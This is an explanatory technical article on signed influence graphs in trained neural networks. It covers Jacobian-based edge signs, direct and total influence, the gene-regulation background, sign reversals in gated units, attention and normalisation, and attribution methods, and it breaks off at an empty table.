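# Signed influence graphs between units in trained neural networks

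## What is a signed influence graph?

A signed influence graph describes a neural network as a set of nodes and arrows. The nodes stand for quantities inside the network, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first quantity affects the second. The arrow is marked plus if a small increase in the first quantity raises the second, and minus if it lowers it. Biologists have long drawn such diagrams for genes that switch one another on and off. For a trained neural network, a computer can find the signs without lab experiments, because the network is a known mathematical function and each sign is the sign of a derivative. It is less clear how useful the signs are, because each one describes the effect of a very small change at one input, while people who study networks usually want to know what happens over many inputs, or when they switch part of the network off.

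### Units, weights and slopes

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. In the simplest design, the feedforward network, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the data. The two activation functions that matter here are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply in the middle and flattens at both ends. Without such curves between layers, each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the effect of each input on each output would never vary.

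Each node in an influence graph is a "unit", meaning a single number inside the network. Units are often neurons, but a unit can also be a channel in an image network (the output of one filter), the output of a larger component along a chosen direction, or a feature. A feature is a direction in the network's activations, identified using a separately trained dictionary, whose strength on a given input is one number.

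The sign of an arrow comes from a partial derivative. If a quantity f depends on two others, a and b, the partial derivative of f with respect to a, written ∂f/∂a, is the rate at which f changes when a changes by a tiny amount and b stays fixed. If f = 3a − 2b, then ∂f/∂a = 3 and ∂f/∂b = −2, whatever the values of a and b. If f = ab, then ∂f/∂a = b, so the effect of a on f has the same sign as b. A derivative must therefore be evaluated at a particular point. In a feedforward network, the input specifies that point because it determines every quantity inside the network.

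With m targets and n sources there are m × n partial derivatives. Mathematicians arrange them in a table, the Jacobian matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of target i with respect to source j at the chosen input. For an ordinary layer the entries are easy to write down. Let u_i be the sum arriving at neuron i, f its activation function and W_ij the weight from neuron j. Then

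∂x_i/∂x_j = f′(u_i) · W_ij,

which is the weight times the slope of the curve at the place where neuron i happens to sit. A positive entry gives an activating edge from j to i, a negative entry gives an inhibitory edge, and a zero entry gives no edge.

### Direct and total influence

When a graph has nodes between a and b, "the effect of a on b" can mean two things. The direct influence is the derivative of b with respect to a when every other node is held fixed. The total influence is the derivative when everything between a and b can change in response to a. Edges record direct influences, but someone who plans to change a and observe b will usually want the total influence.

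The chain rule of calculus connects the two. In a graph without loops,

total influence of a on b = the sum, over all directed paths from a to b, of the product of the direct influences along each path.

A small change in a spreads along every path from a to b. Each edge multiplies the change by its own derivative, and the results add up at b. In a layered network, this sum equals a product of Jacobian matrices, one per layer. Software computes it in that form because listing the paths would be impractical. Three hidden layers of 100 neurons give a million paths from one input to one output.

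The path sign is the product of the edge signs along a path. A path with an even number of inhibitory edges is positive, so inhibiting an inhibitor counts as activation, and a path with an odd number is negative. If all the paths from a to b have the same sign, the total influence has that sign too, however strong or weak the individual edges are. If the paths have different signs, the sign of the total influence also depends on the edges' magnitudes. Graph theorists call a signed graph structurally balanced if, for every pair of nodes, all the paths between them have the same sign even when edge directions are ignored.

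The sign of an edge can also depend on a convention. A neuron has a natural orientation, since its output is the number that the next layer receives. For a direction in activation space, the choice of which way counts as positive can be arbitrary, and reversing it flips the sign of every edge into and out of that node. A path through the node includes two of these edges, so its sign doesn't change. Path signs between other nodes therefore depend less on this choice than the signs of single edges do.

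### A network for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the function of two binary inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A very small network computes it:

- s = x1 + x2
- h1 = ReLU(s)
- h2 = ReLU(s − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

For the input (0, 0), every quantity is 0. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), s = 1, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so y = 1. For (1, 1), s = 2, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so y = 2 − 2 = 0. The unit h1 counts the active inputs, and h2 is nonzero only when both inputs are active, in which case it cancels h1's contribution to y.

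The signed graph has six nodes and at most six edges. Activating edges run from x1 and x2 to s, from s to h1 and h2, and from h1 to y. The one inhibitory edge runs from h2 to y. No edge runs from x1 to y, because x1 can affect y only through s. Two paths lead from x1 to y. The path through h1 is positive, and the path through h2 is negative because it contains one inhibitory edge. The derivatives at two inputs are as follows.

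| | at (0.2, 0.2) | at (0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| h1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| y | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| edge s → h1 | +1 | +1 |
| edge s → h2 | 0 | +1 |
| path x1 → s → h1 → y | 1 · 1 · 1 = +1 | 1 · 1 · 1 = +1 |
| path x1 → s → h2 → y | 1 · 0 · (−2) = 0 | 1 · 1 · (−2) = −2 |
| total influence of x1 on y | +1 | −1 |

Changing x1 slightly at each input confirms this. Moving x1 from 0.20 to 0.21 at the first input raises y from 0.40 to 0.41, and moving it from 0.90 to 0.91 at the second lowers y from 0.20 to 0.19. The total influence has changed sign although no edge has turned from activating to inhibitory. At the first input, h2 is on the flat part of its ReLU, so the edge from s to h2 is missing. At the second input, the edge is present and completes the stronger of two opposing paths.

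The two inputs in the table are not binary because three of the four binary inputs put s at exactly 0 or exactly 1, where one of the ReLU curves has a corner and therefore no derivative. At (1, 0), the output y is at a peak, so nudging x1 in either direction lowers it. Software still assigns the corner a slope, usually zero, and would report a total influence of +1 at (1, 0).

The network also shows that direct influence depends on which nodes the graph includes. If we leave out h2, the graph has a direct inhibitory edge of strength −2 from s to y whenever s exceeds 1, because y still responds to s when h1 stays fixed. The total influence of x1 on y does not change. A reader cannot tell from the graph whether such an edge is a real connection or the effect of an omitted unit.

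### Genes, signed graphs and feedback

The terms "activation" and "inhibition" come from the study of gene regulation. A gene activates another when its protein product increases the other gene's expression, and inhibits, or represses, it when the product reduces that expression. Biologists recorded only the sign because they lacked more detailed data. Soulé (2003), in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*, observes that experiments can often establish that one gene activates another in a given tissue, while the strength of the interaction, the concentrations and the kinetics remain unknown. In a trained neural network, however, every magnitude is available, so dropping the magnitudes is a choice that needs to be justified.

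The biologist René Thomas tried to draw conclusions about a system's behavior from the signs alone. His rules concern circuits, which are directed paths that return to their starting point. The sign of a circuit is the product of its edge signs. *The Planar Case of Thomas Positive Circuits Conjecture* (2026) explains that each variable in a positive circuit activates itself through the others, while each variable in a negative circuit inhibits itself. Thomas conjectured that a system can have several stationary states only if it contains a positive circuit, and sustained oscillation only if it contains a negative one. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (2018) dates the conjecture to 1980. Several stationary states could explain how cells with the same genes become different tissues.

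To prove the conjecture about stationary states, Soulé needed a precise definition of the graph. He modelled the concentrations by a differential equation, dx/dt = F(x). For each state a, he defined a graph G(a) with an edge from j to i whenever ∂F_i/∂x_j is nonzero at a, and gave the edge the sign of that derivative. The graph depends on the state because one gene may activate another at some concentrations and repress it at others. The theorem states that if F has at least two nondegenerate zeroes on an open domain, then the graph contains a positive circuit at some state. The proof uses a criterion that economists had developed to decide when prices are unique. If no state has a positive circuit, certain determinants built from the Jacobian are never negative, which rules out a second nondegenerate stationary state.

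The definition of the graph carries over from biology to neural networks, but most of the theorems do not. Soulé's derivatives measure how one concentration affects the rate of change of another, whereas the derivatives in a feedforward network measure how one value affects another. A feedforward network also has no directed circuits, so Thomas's rules do not apply to it.

In mathematics, Frank Harary named signed graphs in 1953 and defined balance for them. He and Dorwin Cartwright then used them to generalise a psychological theory about friendship and enmity in groups of three. The edges in this tradition have no direction, and their signs don't come from derivatives. The tradition has supplied the tools for testing whether the signs across a whole graph are consistent with one another.

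### The graph of linear influences

In *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics*, Cessac and Samuelides applied the Jacobian construction to networks of model neurons. Siri, Berry and colleagues (2007) named the result the "graph of linear influences" in *A mathematical analysis of the effects of Hebbian learning rules*. The networks in both works are recurrent, so neurons feed back on one another. All neurons update together in discrete steps, each applying a sigmoid to the weighted sum of the others' outputs plus a constant input. An edge runs from neuron j to neuron i if a slight increase in j changes i at the next step. The edge is positive if i rises and negative if i falls. The graph changes with the state of the network, even though the weights stay constant during a run.

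Siri and colleagues prefer this graph to the weight matrix, which is simpler and does not vary with the network's state, mainly because of saturation. A change in neuron j affects neuron i by f′(u_i) · W_ij times the size of the change. When u_i is far from zero, the sigmoid f is almost flat, so even a large weight transmits almost nothing. Siri and colleagues also studied learning under Hebbian rules, in which the weight between two neurons grows if both are active. If old weights do not decay, the weights may grow without limit, but the larger sums push the neurons into saturation. The influences between them then shrink, even though the weights alone would suggest that the coupling was getting stronger.

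The influence of one neuron on another also depends on the paths between them. In an example from Cessac and Samuelides, neuron 1 excites neuron 3 and also excites neuron 5, which inhibits neuron 3. The net effect of neuron 1 on neuron 3 depends on the state of all three neurons as well as on the weights. Like the exclusive-or network, this example has one positive and one negative route to the same target. Cessac and Samuelides write the average response of one neuron to a weak signal at another as a sum over all paths of a given length. Each path contributes the product of its weights, which is fixed, multiplied by the average product of the slopes along the path, which depends on the dynamics. Two neurons may therefore influence each other strongly without any synapse between them, or hardly at all despite having one.

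The advantage lies in the strengths of the edges, which change with the state and can change the sign of a sum over paths. Each edge in these networks has the same sign as its weight in every state, because a sigmoid slopes upward everywhere, as Cessac and Samuelides point out. A list of weight signs would therefore work as well for single edges. In some cases, the signs are even enough to draw a conclusion about the whole system. Cessac and Samuelides cite a theorem of Morris Hirsch on cooperative systems, in which no variable ever inhibits another. Under a technical condition on the Jacobian, almost every bounded trajectory of such a system ends up at fixed points. This guarantee does not extend to networks with mixed signs.

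The chain rule makes the sum over paths exact for a single input, but it does not generally hold for edges averaged over many states. The averaged Jacobian gives the correct average response after one time step, but multiplying averaged edges does not generally give the correct average response after two. Suppose a path has two edges, each with strength +1 in half of all states and 0 in the other half, and the two are never present together. Each edge averages 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25, even though the path transmits nothing in any state.

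### Slope, intervention and mechanism

If an activating edge from a to b is read as "a promotes b", it can mean several things, each of which requires different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a positive edge from a to b means that at a given input, with the other nodes fixed, a very small increase in a raises b. Computing the derivative is enough to establish this, except at the corners of ReLU curves.

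The same edge can instead be used to predict the effect of an intervention. Cessac and Samuelides thought of influence this way. They rejected correlation as a measure because a strong correlation between two neurons does not reveal which one acts on the other. They proposed exciting one neuron with a weak signal and comparing the other neuron's behavior with and without it. The slope predicts the effect of a weak enough signal, but it may not predict the effect of a larger change. In the exclusive-or network at the input (0, 0.9), the total influence of x1 on y is +1, but setting x1 to 1 lowers y from 0.9 to 0.1, because s rises past 1 and h2 becomes active. Ablation, in which the experimenter sets a unit to zero or to some reference value and measures what changes, is usually a large intervention. Ablating h2 at (0.9, 0.9) raises y from 0.2 to 1.8, as expected from the edge of −2, because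 y is linear in h2. At (0.2, 0.2) the edge from h2 to y is still −2, but ablating h2 does nothing because h2 is already zero.

On the most ambitious reading, an edge is part of a mechanism, an account of how the network produces its output. Suppose a second network has k1 = ReLU(s − 1), k2 = ReLU(1 − s) and y = 1 − k1 − k2. It returns the same output as the first for all non-negative inputs, so x1 has the same total influence on y. At (0.2, 0.2), x1 raises y through a chain of activating edges in the first network, but in the second it does so by suppressing k2, which inhibits y. Telling the two mechanisms apart over that range requires examining the internal edges, with the right units chosen as nodes, because measurements of inputs and outputs would be identical.

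Even an internal edge with the correct sign may not represent activation. Soulé, in *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation*, gives the example of a reversible chemical reaction in which a compound X turns into Y and Y turns back into X. More Y means faster production of X, and more X means faster production of Y, so both derivatives are positive and the graph shows two compounds activating each other, although neither regulates the other. Because such reactions are common, most protein networks satisfy Thomas's condition trivially, and it excludes none of them. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* partly fixes this by requiring that a positive circuit not use the same reaction twice. Checking this requires the list of reactions, which the signs of the Jacobian do not contain.

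## When does the sign of a weight fix the sign of an influence?

The direct influence of one neuron on another is a weight times the slope of the activation function, and only the slope depends on the input. If the slope is never negative, the weights alone determine the sign of every edge, and one signed graph applies to all inputs. Older image networks mostly meet this condition, but current language models violate it in several places, some of which matter much more than others.

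### The sign lemma

Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025), in *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, prove the favourable case as a lemma. They stack the values of all the units into one vector z and all the weights into one matrix A, where A_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, or zero if no connection exists. With b for the biases, the network satisfies

z = f(Az + b),

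where f applies to each unit its own activation function. Let F(z) be the Jacobian of the right-hand side. Lemma 1 states that if every activation function has a non-negative derivative, then

sgn F(z) = sgn(diag(I(z)) · A).

Here sgn replaces each entry of a matrix with +1, −1 or 0, and diag(I(z)) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one.

The proof starts from the same product of slope and weight, F_ij = f_i′(q_i) · A_ij, where q_i is the summed input to unit i. Row i of the Jacobian is therefore row i of the weight matrix multiplied by f_i′(q_i), which is never negative. If the slope is positive, every entry in the row keeps its sign, and if it is zero, the whole row becomes zero. At the corner of a ReLU, Wendin and colleagues use a generalised derivative, which is also never negative.

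An input can switch a direct edge off but cannot reverse its sign. When a unit becomes inactive, all its incoming edges disappear. Its outgoing weights are still there, but no small change can pass through the unit, so Wendin and colleagues delete it and all its edges when they draw the graph for a particular image. Each image's graph is therefore part of the same fixed graph.

Several common components fit the lemma, or nearly do. A sigmoid's slope is always positive, so it never removes an edge. Max-pooling passes on the largest of a group of values, so its slope is 1 for the largest and 0 for the rest. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each value, divides by a standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale. After training, the mean and standard deviation are constants, so the slope is constant too. Wendin and colleagues assume that the scale is positive. A negative scale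 would reverse the signs of the unit's incoming edges, but it would do so for every input, so the graph would still be fixed.

Wendin and colleagues apply the lemma to seven pretrained image classifiers, but local response normalisation, used in some versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, violates it. This operation divides each value by a quantity that grows with the squares of its neighbours, so raising one positive value lowers the others. Wendin and colleagues treat these negative derivatives as negligible. With their constants, the correction to a unit's own slope is about 0.3% for an isolated activation of 10 and about 25% for one of 100, the top of the range they report. The slope turns negative only above about 300. The approximation is reasonable for a graph with weighted edges, but a graph that records only signs shows tiny and large negative edges identically, so someone has to choose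 a cutoff.

The lemma covers only direct influences. The total influence of an input can still change sign, as in the exclusive-or network, but Wendin and colleagues prove that it cannot if the graph is structurally balanced.

The nodes also have to be the neurons themselves. Suppose the nodes are two directions, a and b, on either side of a ReLU layer, and a affects b through neurons k1 and k2, which contribute +2 and −3 when active. The influence of a on b is +2 if only k1 is active, −3 if only k2 is active, and −1 if both are. The edge changes sign even though every neuron in the layer satisfies the lemma. A graph whose nodes are learned features can therefore need its signs recomputed for each input, even in a plain ReLU network.

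### Activation functions that slope downward

Most language models now use smoother activation functions instead of ReLU. The Gaussian error linear unit is GELU(t) = t · Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The sigmoid linear unit, also called Swish, is SiLU(t) = t · σ(t), where σ is the sigmoid. Both resemble ReLU, but as t decreases from zero, they fall to a negative minimum and then rise back towards zero, so their slope is negative to the left of the minimum.

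| | slope is negative | most negative slope | lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | never | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | below −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.170 |
| SiLU | below −1.28 | −0.10 | −0.278 |

When the inputs to a SiLU neuron with an incoming weight of +2 sum to 2, the slope is 1.09 and the influence is +2.18. When they sum to −2, the slope is −0.09 and the influence is −0.18, so the edge has changed sign and is a twelfth as strong. Oakland University's *Activation Functions & SwiGLU* explains that a ReLU neuron stuck at large negative sums has a slope of exactly zero, so training can no longer change its weights, while a SiLU neuron can recover because its slope there is not zero.

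In GELU networks, the sign of a weight is still a good guide to the sign of its average influence. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained GELU language models of 29 million to 405 million parameters and averaged each neuron's slope over a sample of inputs. The average was positive for nearly every neuron. Individual inputs can still push a neuron's pre-activation below −0.75, where the slope is negative and the edge reverses sign, but the reversed edge has at most 13% of the strength of its weight.

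Models use the negative side of these curves. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) clamped only the negative sums of a small group of neurons, and the models' predictions and grammar suffered far more than under random controls. This is only weak evidence about reversed edges, because between the lowest point of the curve and zero, the output is negative but the slope is still positive. The harm could therefore come entirely from losing negative outputs, with no reversed edge involved.

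### Gated units

The negative outputs matter a great deal more in a gated unit, which multiplies two numbers together:

h = SiLU(g) · u.

The number g is the gate, and u is the linear input. Their influences on h are

∂h/∂g = SiLU′(g) · u and ∂h/∂u = SiLU(g).

The influence of the gate takes the sign of u as long as g is above −1.28, and the opposite sign below that. The influence of u takes the sign of g, because SiLU(g) is positive exactly when g is. A few values make the reversals visible:

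| g | u | h | influence of g on h | influence of u on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.19 | +2.78 | +0.73 |
| 1 | −3 | −2.19 | −2.78 | +0.73 |
| −0.5 | 3 | −0.57 | +0.78 | −0.19 |
| −0.5 | −3 | 0.57 | −0.78 | −0.19 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

The change from u = 3 to u = −3 at g = 1 reverses an edge of strength 2.78 without weakening it. In an ungated GELU or SiLU neuron, by contrast, reversed edges are always weak. If the gate passes through a sigmoid or a ReLU, which are never negative, the influence of u on h can't be negative either, but the influence of the gate still takes the sign of u.

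In a real network, g and u are both weighted sums of the same inputs x_j, so the direct influence of one input on the neuron has two terms:

∂h/∂x_j = SiLU′(g) · u · w_gate,j + SiLU(g) · w_in,j.

If both weights are +1, the influence at g = 1 is +3.51 when u = 3 and −2.05 when u = −3. Two positive weights can therefore give an inhibitory edge.

### Sorting gated neurons by their weights

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers and feedforward layers alternate, each computing something from the stream and adding the result back. A neuron in a gated feedforward layer has three weight vectors. The vectors w_gate and w_in determine g and u, and w_out is the direction the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to h.

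Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified such neurons by the cosines between these vectors. If w_in and w_out point in nearly the same direction (cosine near 1), the neuron adds more of the direction it responds to, at least while its gate is open. If they point in nearly opposite directions (cosine near −1), it removes some of that direction.

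The sign of either vector on its own carries no information. Reversing w_in and w_out together flips u and flips the direction in which the neuron acts, so the neuron's effect does not change. The reversal also flips the cosine between w_gate and w_out, and so Gerstner and Schütze ignore the sign of that cosine. They use a threshold of 0.5 and obtain six classes:

| | w_gate parallel to w_out, in either sense | w_gate unrelated to w_out |
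|---|---|---|
| w_in along w_out | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| w_in against w_out | depletion | conditional depletion |
| w_in unrelated to w_out | proportional change | orthogonal output |

In all 12 models examined, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal output class, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In layers 7 to 11, the share outside the orthogonal output class rose to half.

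These labels describe a neuron with an open gate. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a conditional enrichment neuron whose w_in and w_out both represent the word "review" and whose gate responds when a verb is likely to come next. When the gate is open and "review" is present in the stream, the neuron strengthens it. When the gate is slightly negative, SiLU(g) is also negative, and the neuron weakens "review" instead.

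Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found a real case in the last layer of OLMo-7B, where neuron 9634 is labeled from its weights as depleting the word "again". Using *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, they recorded the signs of the neuron's gate (g) and linear input (u) over about 20 million tokens. The two input vectors are so similar that g and u should usually have the same sign, but on 67.7% of tokens g was positive and u negative. Both were negative on 17.34%, and in the strongest of these cases "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". There the neuron strengthened "again", contrary to its label. Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies partly because they expected them to be interpretable, so this one neuron is weak evidence of how common such reversals are.

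Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, examined neurons across whole layers in ten gated models. They call a neuron strengthening if its output weights point along its linear input weights, after adjusting for the normalisation layer's scale, and weakening otherwise. Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers are strengthening. But at a typical token, between 62% and 83% of the gates are closed, meaning g is zero or negative, and a strengthening neuron with a closed gate subtracts a little of the direction it responds to. The weights alone are therefore not enough to conclude that these layers amplify their input.

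Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the combined effect by giving a layer's input a small push in a random direction. On average, the layer's output opposed the push by 15% to 46% of its size, although some directions were amplified. In every gated model, at least 59% of this resistance came from strengthening neurons whose gates were closed. To check the cause, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually flattening the negative side of SiLU to zero. The average resistance fell to 2%, compared with 29% in a copy trained on the same data with the usual curve.

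In layers without gates, the signs of the weights correctly predict the sign of the influence. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which use plain GELU neurons, also resist small pushes, but do so through active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. Oh and colleagues observed the same arrangement in their largest GELU models, where 83.2% of neurons had opposed weights after training, compared with half at the start. Gated and ungated layers thus resist small pushes in much the same way, although the weight signs in one are mostly opposite to those in the other. Comparing only their weight signs would suggest a difference in function that does not appear in their influences.

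### Attention and normalisation

An attention layer combines information from several tokens. For each one it computes a score s_j and a value v_j, turns the scores into positive weights a_j that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average o = Σ a_j v_j. The conversion from scores to weights is the softmax, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k). Raising the score of token j increases a_j and shrinks all the other weights in proportion, and the chain rule gives

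∂o/∂s_j = a_j (v_j − o).

The sign of the influence depends on whether the value of token j is above or below the current average. Suppose three tokens have the values 2, 5 and 11 and the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the average is o = 4.7. Raising the score of the token with value 5 then raises the output, with an influence of +0.09. If the score of the token with value 11 goes up by 0.69, the average becomes 5.75, and the influence of the token with value 5 becomes −0.19. The edge has changed sign because another token's score changed, while the token's own value and score stayed the same.

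The influence of a value on the output is a_j, which is always positive, so the edges from values to the output have fixed signs. Edges that act through the attention weights can change sign. The scores add another possible reversal, since each one is proportional to the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from token j. Raising a coordinate of the query raises the score if the matching coordinate of the key is positive and lowers it if it is negative.

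Normalisation layers link all the coordinates of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the d coordinates and divides by their standard deviation s, so that y_i = (x_i − mean)/s. For two different coordinates,

∂y_i/∂x_j = −(1 + y_i y_j) / (d · s).

Raising one coordinate usually lowers the other outputs because it raises the mean. It raises output i instead when y_i y_j is below −1, which happens when coordinates i and j are far enough from the mean on opposite sides. For x = (−3, −1, 1, 3), the influences of the last coordinate on the four outputs are +0.09, −0.04, −0.18 and +0.13. The first output rises because the larger standard deviation moves it closer to zero.

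Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Dam and Gopalakrishnan write its Jacobian as a positive factor times the learned scales times a projection that removes the direction of x. With a positive scale, raising x_j therefore lowers a different output i if x_i and x_j have the same sign and raises it if they have opposite signs. Each of these cross-influences is usually tiny in a stream with thousands of coordinates, but together they cancel any change that only rescales x. A graph that omits them would pass such a change on at full strength.

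### One graph or many

In a feedforward, convolutional or recurrent network with ReLU or sigmoid neurons, one fixed graph gives the correct signs for every input, provided that its nodes are neurons and any normalisation uses constants. The input only determines which edges are present. If GELU or SiLU replaces ReLU in a network without gates, the fixed graph will have some wrong signs on some inputs, but only on edges that are at most 13% as strong as their weights.

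A transformer, even an ungated one, needs a separate graph for each input because its attention and normalisation layers can reverse the sign of an influence from one input to another. Analysts can remove these reversals by freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one input, but those values apply only to that input. Some edges keep the same sign for every input. The edges from a neuron to the residual stream have the signs of the neuron's output weights, and the edges from values to attention outputs are always activating. A single graph could show these edges with fixed signs and mark the rest as variable.

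Designers could also build networks with more fixed signs, for example by using ReLU in the gates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small 51-million-parameter models without the negative side of SiLU and detected no loss in performance. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was first trained with the full SiLU, did get worse when they removed the negative side. Its prediction loss was 2.89, against 2.72 for the copy that kept the full SiLU, and the gap was still narrowing when training stopped. Even with ReLU, a gate's influence would still take the sign of the number it multiplies.

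## How is a signed graph computed from a trained network?

Every method for computing a signed graph starts from a derivative, which standard software can compute for any trained network. The methods differ in which units they use as nodes and in whether they multiply the derivative by something before taking the sign. In a graph of slopes, a plus means that raising the source would raise the target. In a graph of contributions, a plus means that the target is higher than it would be if the source were at zero or some other reference value. The two graphs often agree, but they can give the same edge opposite signs.

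### Slopes between neurons

The most direct procedure uses neurons as nodes and computes the Jacobian at one input. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, describes it in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems through their inputs. For a feedforward network it has four steps:

1. Run the network on the chosen input and record the sums arriving at each layer ℓ, z_ℓ = W_ℓ · h_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ, where h_(ℓ−1) is the output of the previous layer.
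2. Evaluate the slope of the activation function at each sum and put the slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D_ℓ.
3. Compute the layer Jacobian J_ℓ = D_ℓ · W_ℓ. Its entries are the direct influences of one layer's neurons on the next layer's.
4. Multiply the layer Jacobians, B_ℓ = J_ℓ · J_(ℓ−1) · … · J_1. The entries of B_ℓ are the total influences of the network's inputs on the neurons in layer ℓ.

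Moon applies this to a network with one input x, two hidden layers of two neurons each (here p1 and p2, then q1 and q2) and one output y. Moon calls the activation function SwiGLU, which is normally the name of a gated unit, but the published numbers match an ordinary SiLU. At x = 0.5, the published weights give these direct influences:

| edge | weight | slope at the target | direct influence |
|---|---|---|---|
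| x → p1 | 1.0 | 0.740 | +0.740 |
| x → p2 | −0.5 | 0.475 | −0.238 |
| p1 → q1 | 0.8 | 0.676 | +0.540 |
| p2 → q1 | −0.4 | 0.676 | −0.270 |
| p1 → q2 | 0.5 | 0.467 | +0.233 |
| p2 → q2 | 0.9 | 0.467 | +0.420 |
| q1 → y | 1.1 | 0.626 | +0.689 |
| q2 → y | −0.7 | 0.626 | −0.438 |

Two paths lead from x to q2. The one through p1 contributes about +0.17 and the one through p2 about −0.10, so the total influence of x on q2 is only +0.07.

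Moon then reduces the Jacobians to one importance score per neuron. B stacks the influences of the input on all hidden neurons, and C contains the direct influences of the hidden neurons on the output. BBᵀ measures how strongly the input drives each neuron, and CᵀC measures how strongly each neuron affects the output. The eigenvectors of their product are patterns of hidden activity that the input can excite and that affect the output. A neuron's score is the sum of its squared components in these patterns, each weighted by the pattern's strength. In the example, p1 scores 0.191, q1 scores 0.075, p2 scores 0.020 and q2 scores 0.002.

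Squaring removes the signs, so the scores do not show that x inhibits p2 or that q2 inhibits y. The ranking also depends only on how strongly the input drives each neuron, because a single input gives only one pattern, which is proportional to B. The neurons p1 and p2 have no direct edge to the output, so their entries in C are zero. Their total influences on y, from the table, are +0.27 for p1 and −0.37 for p2. So p2 has a stronger effect on the output than p1, in the opposite direction, even though its importance score is about a tenth of p1's.

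Moon's second example, a GELU network with two inputs, loses something more serious. Moon compares the input (0.3, −0.2) with (−2, −2) and reports that the network is less sensitive at the second point because its neurons are saturated. According to the published weights, the sums arriving at the three first-layer neurons at (−2, −2) are −0.9, −2.5 and −1.6. All three lie below −0.75, where the slope of GELU is negative, so all six edges from the inputs to the first layer have reversed. A squared sensitivity can only register that they have become weaker. (Moon gives the first neuron's squared sensitivity at this point as 0.110, but the weights imply about 0.002.)

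These calculations take little compute. A layer Jacobian is the weight matrix with its rows rescaled. In a large network, software uses a backward pass instead of building whole Jacobians. The pass applies the chain rule from one target back through the network and finds the derivative of that target with respect to every earlier unit at once. One backward pass takes roughly as much compute as running the network twice, and a graph with a thousand targets needs a thousand backward passes.

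A backward pass gives total influences by default. To get direct influences, the analyst applies a stop-gradient to the other nodes. This treats their values as constants, so no influence passes through them.

### Contributions

Many methods multiply the slope by the source's activation:

contribution of a to b = a · ∂b/∂a.

If b is a weighted sum of its sources, their contributions plus the bias add up to b. But the sign of each contribution depends on the sign of a as well as the sign of the slope.

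In Moon's first network, p2 receives a summed input of −0.05 and has an activation of −0.024. The edge from p2 to q1 has a slope of −0.270, so its contribution is (−0.024) · (−0.270), or about +0.007. The edge from p2 to q2 has a slope of +0.420 and a contribution of −0.010. Both edges change sign between the slope graph and the contribution graph, although the network and input are the same.

Both graphs are correct. The slope is negative because raising p2 slightly would lower q1. The contribution is positive because p2 is currently below zero, which makes q1 higher than it would be if p2 were zero. The slope is useful for predicting the effect of a small change to p2, and the contribution is useful for predicting the effect of setting p2 to zero (ablating it), which would lower q1 by roughly that amount. An edge cannot have opposite signs in the two graphs if all activations are non-negative,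 as in a ReLU network. It can for GELU and SiLU neurons, gated units, and any direction in activation space along which the network's values fall on both sides of zero.

Zero is often an unnatural reference value, because a unit may never be zero in normal operation. Researchers therefore often compare two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the name of a person. In activation patching, they copy a unit's value from one run into the other and measure the change in some number L that summarises the output. For a language model, L is often the difference between two logits, the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, note that patching requires a new forward pass at every step, and that this expense motivated attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a derivative:

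estimated effect of replacing a with a′ = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a.

Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to connections. For an edge from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output between the two inputs by the derivative of L with respect to v's input. Scoring every edge in the network takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

The sign of such a score describes the effect on L, not on v. Suppose u is 2 higher on the other input, raising u by 1 raises v's input by 1, and raising v's input by 1 lowers L by 3. The edge's score is then 2 · 1 · (−3) = −6, even though u activates v. The sign also depends on which input supplies the replacement values, because swapping the inputs reverses the sign of the difference in u. An analyst would have to compute the slope from u to v separately to draw a signed influence graph of the kind defined earlier.

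Attribution patching uses the slope at one point to estimate the effect of what may be a large change. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

contribution of x_i = (x_i − x_i′) · (average of ∂y/∂x_i along the line).

The contributions add up to the actual difference in output, y(x) − y(x′). The exclusive-or network shows how much this can matter. At (0.9, 0.9), with (0, 0) as the reference, the methods give:

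| | x1 | x2 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
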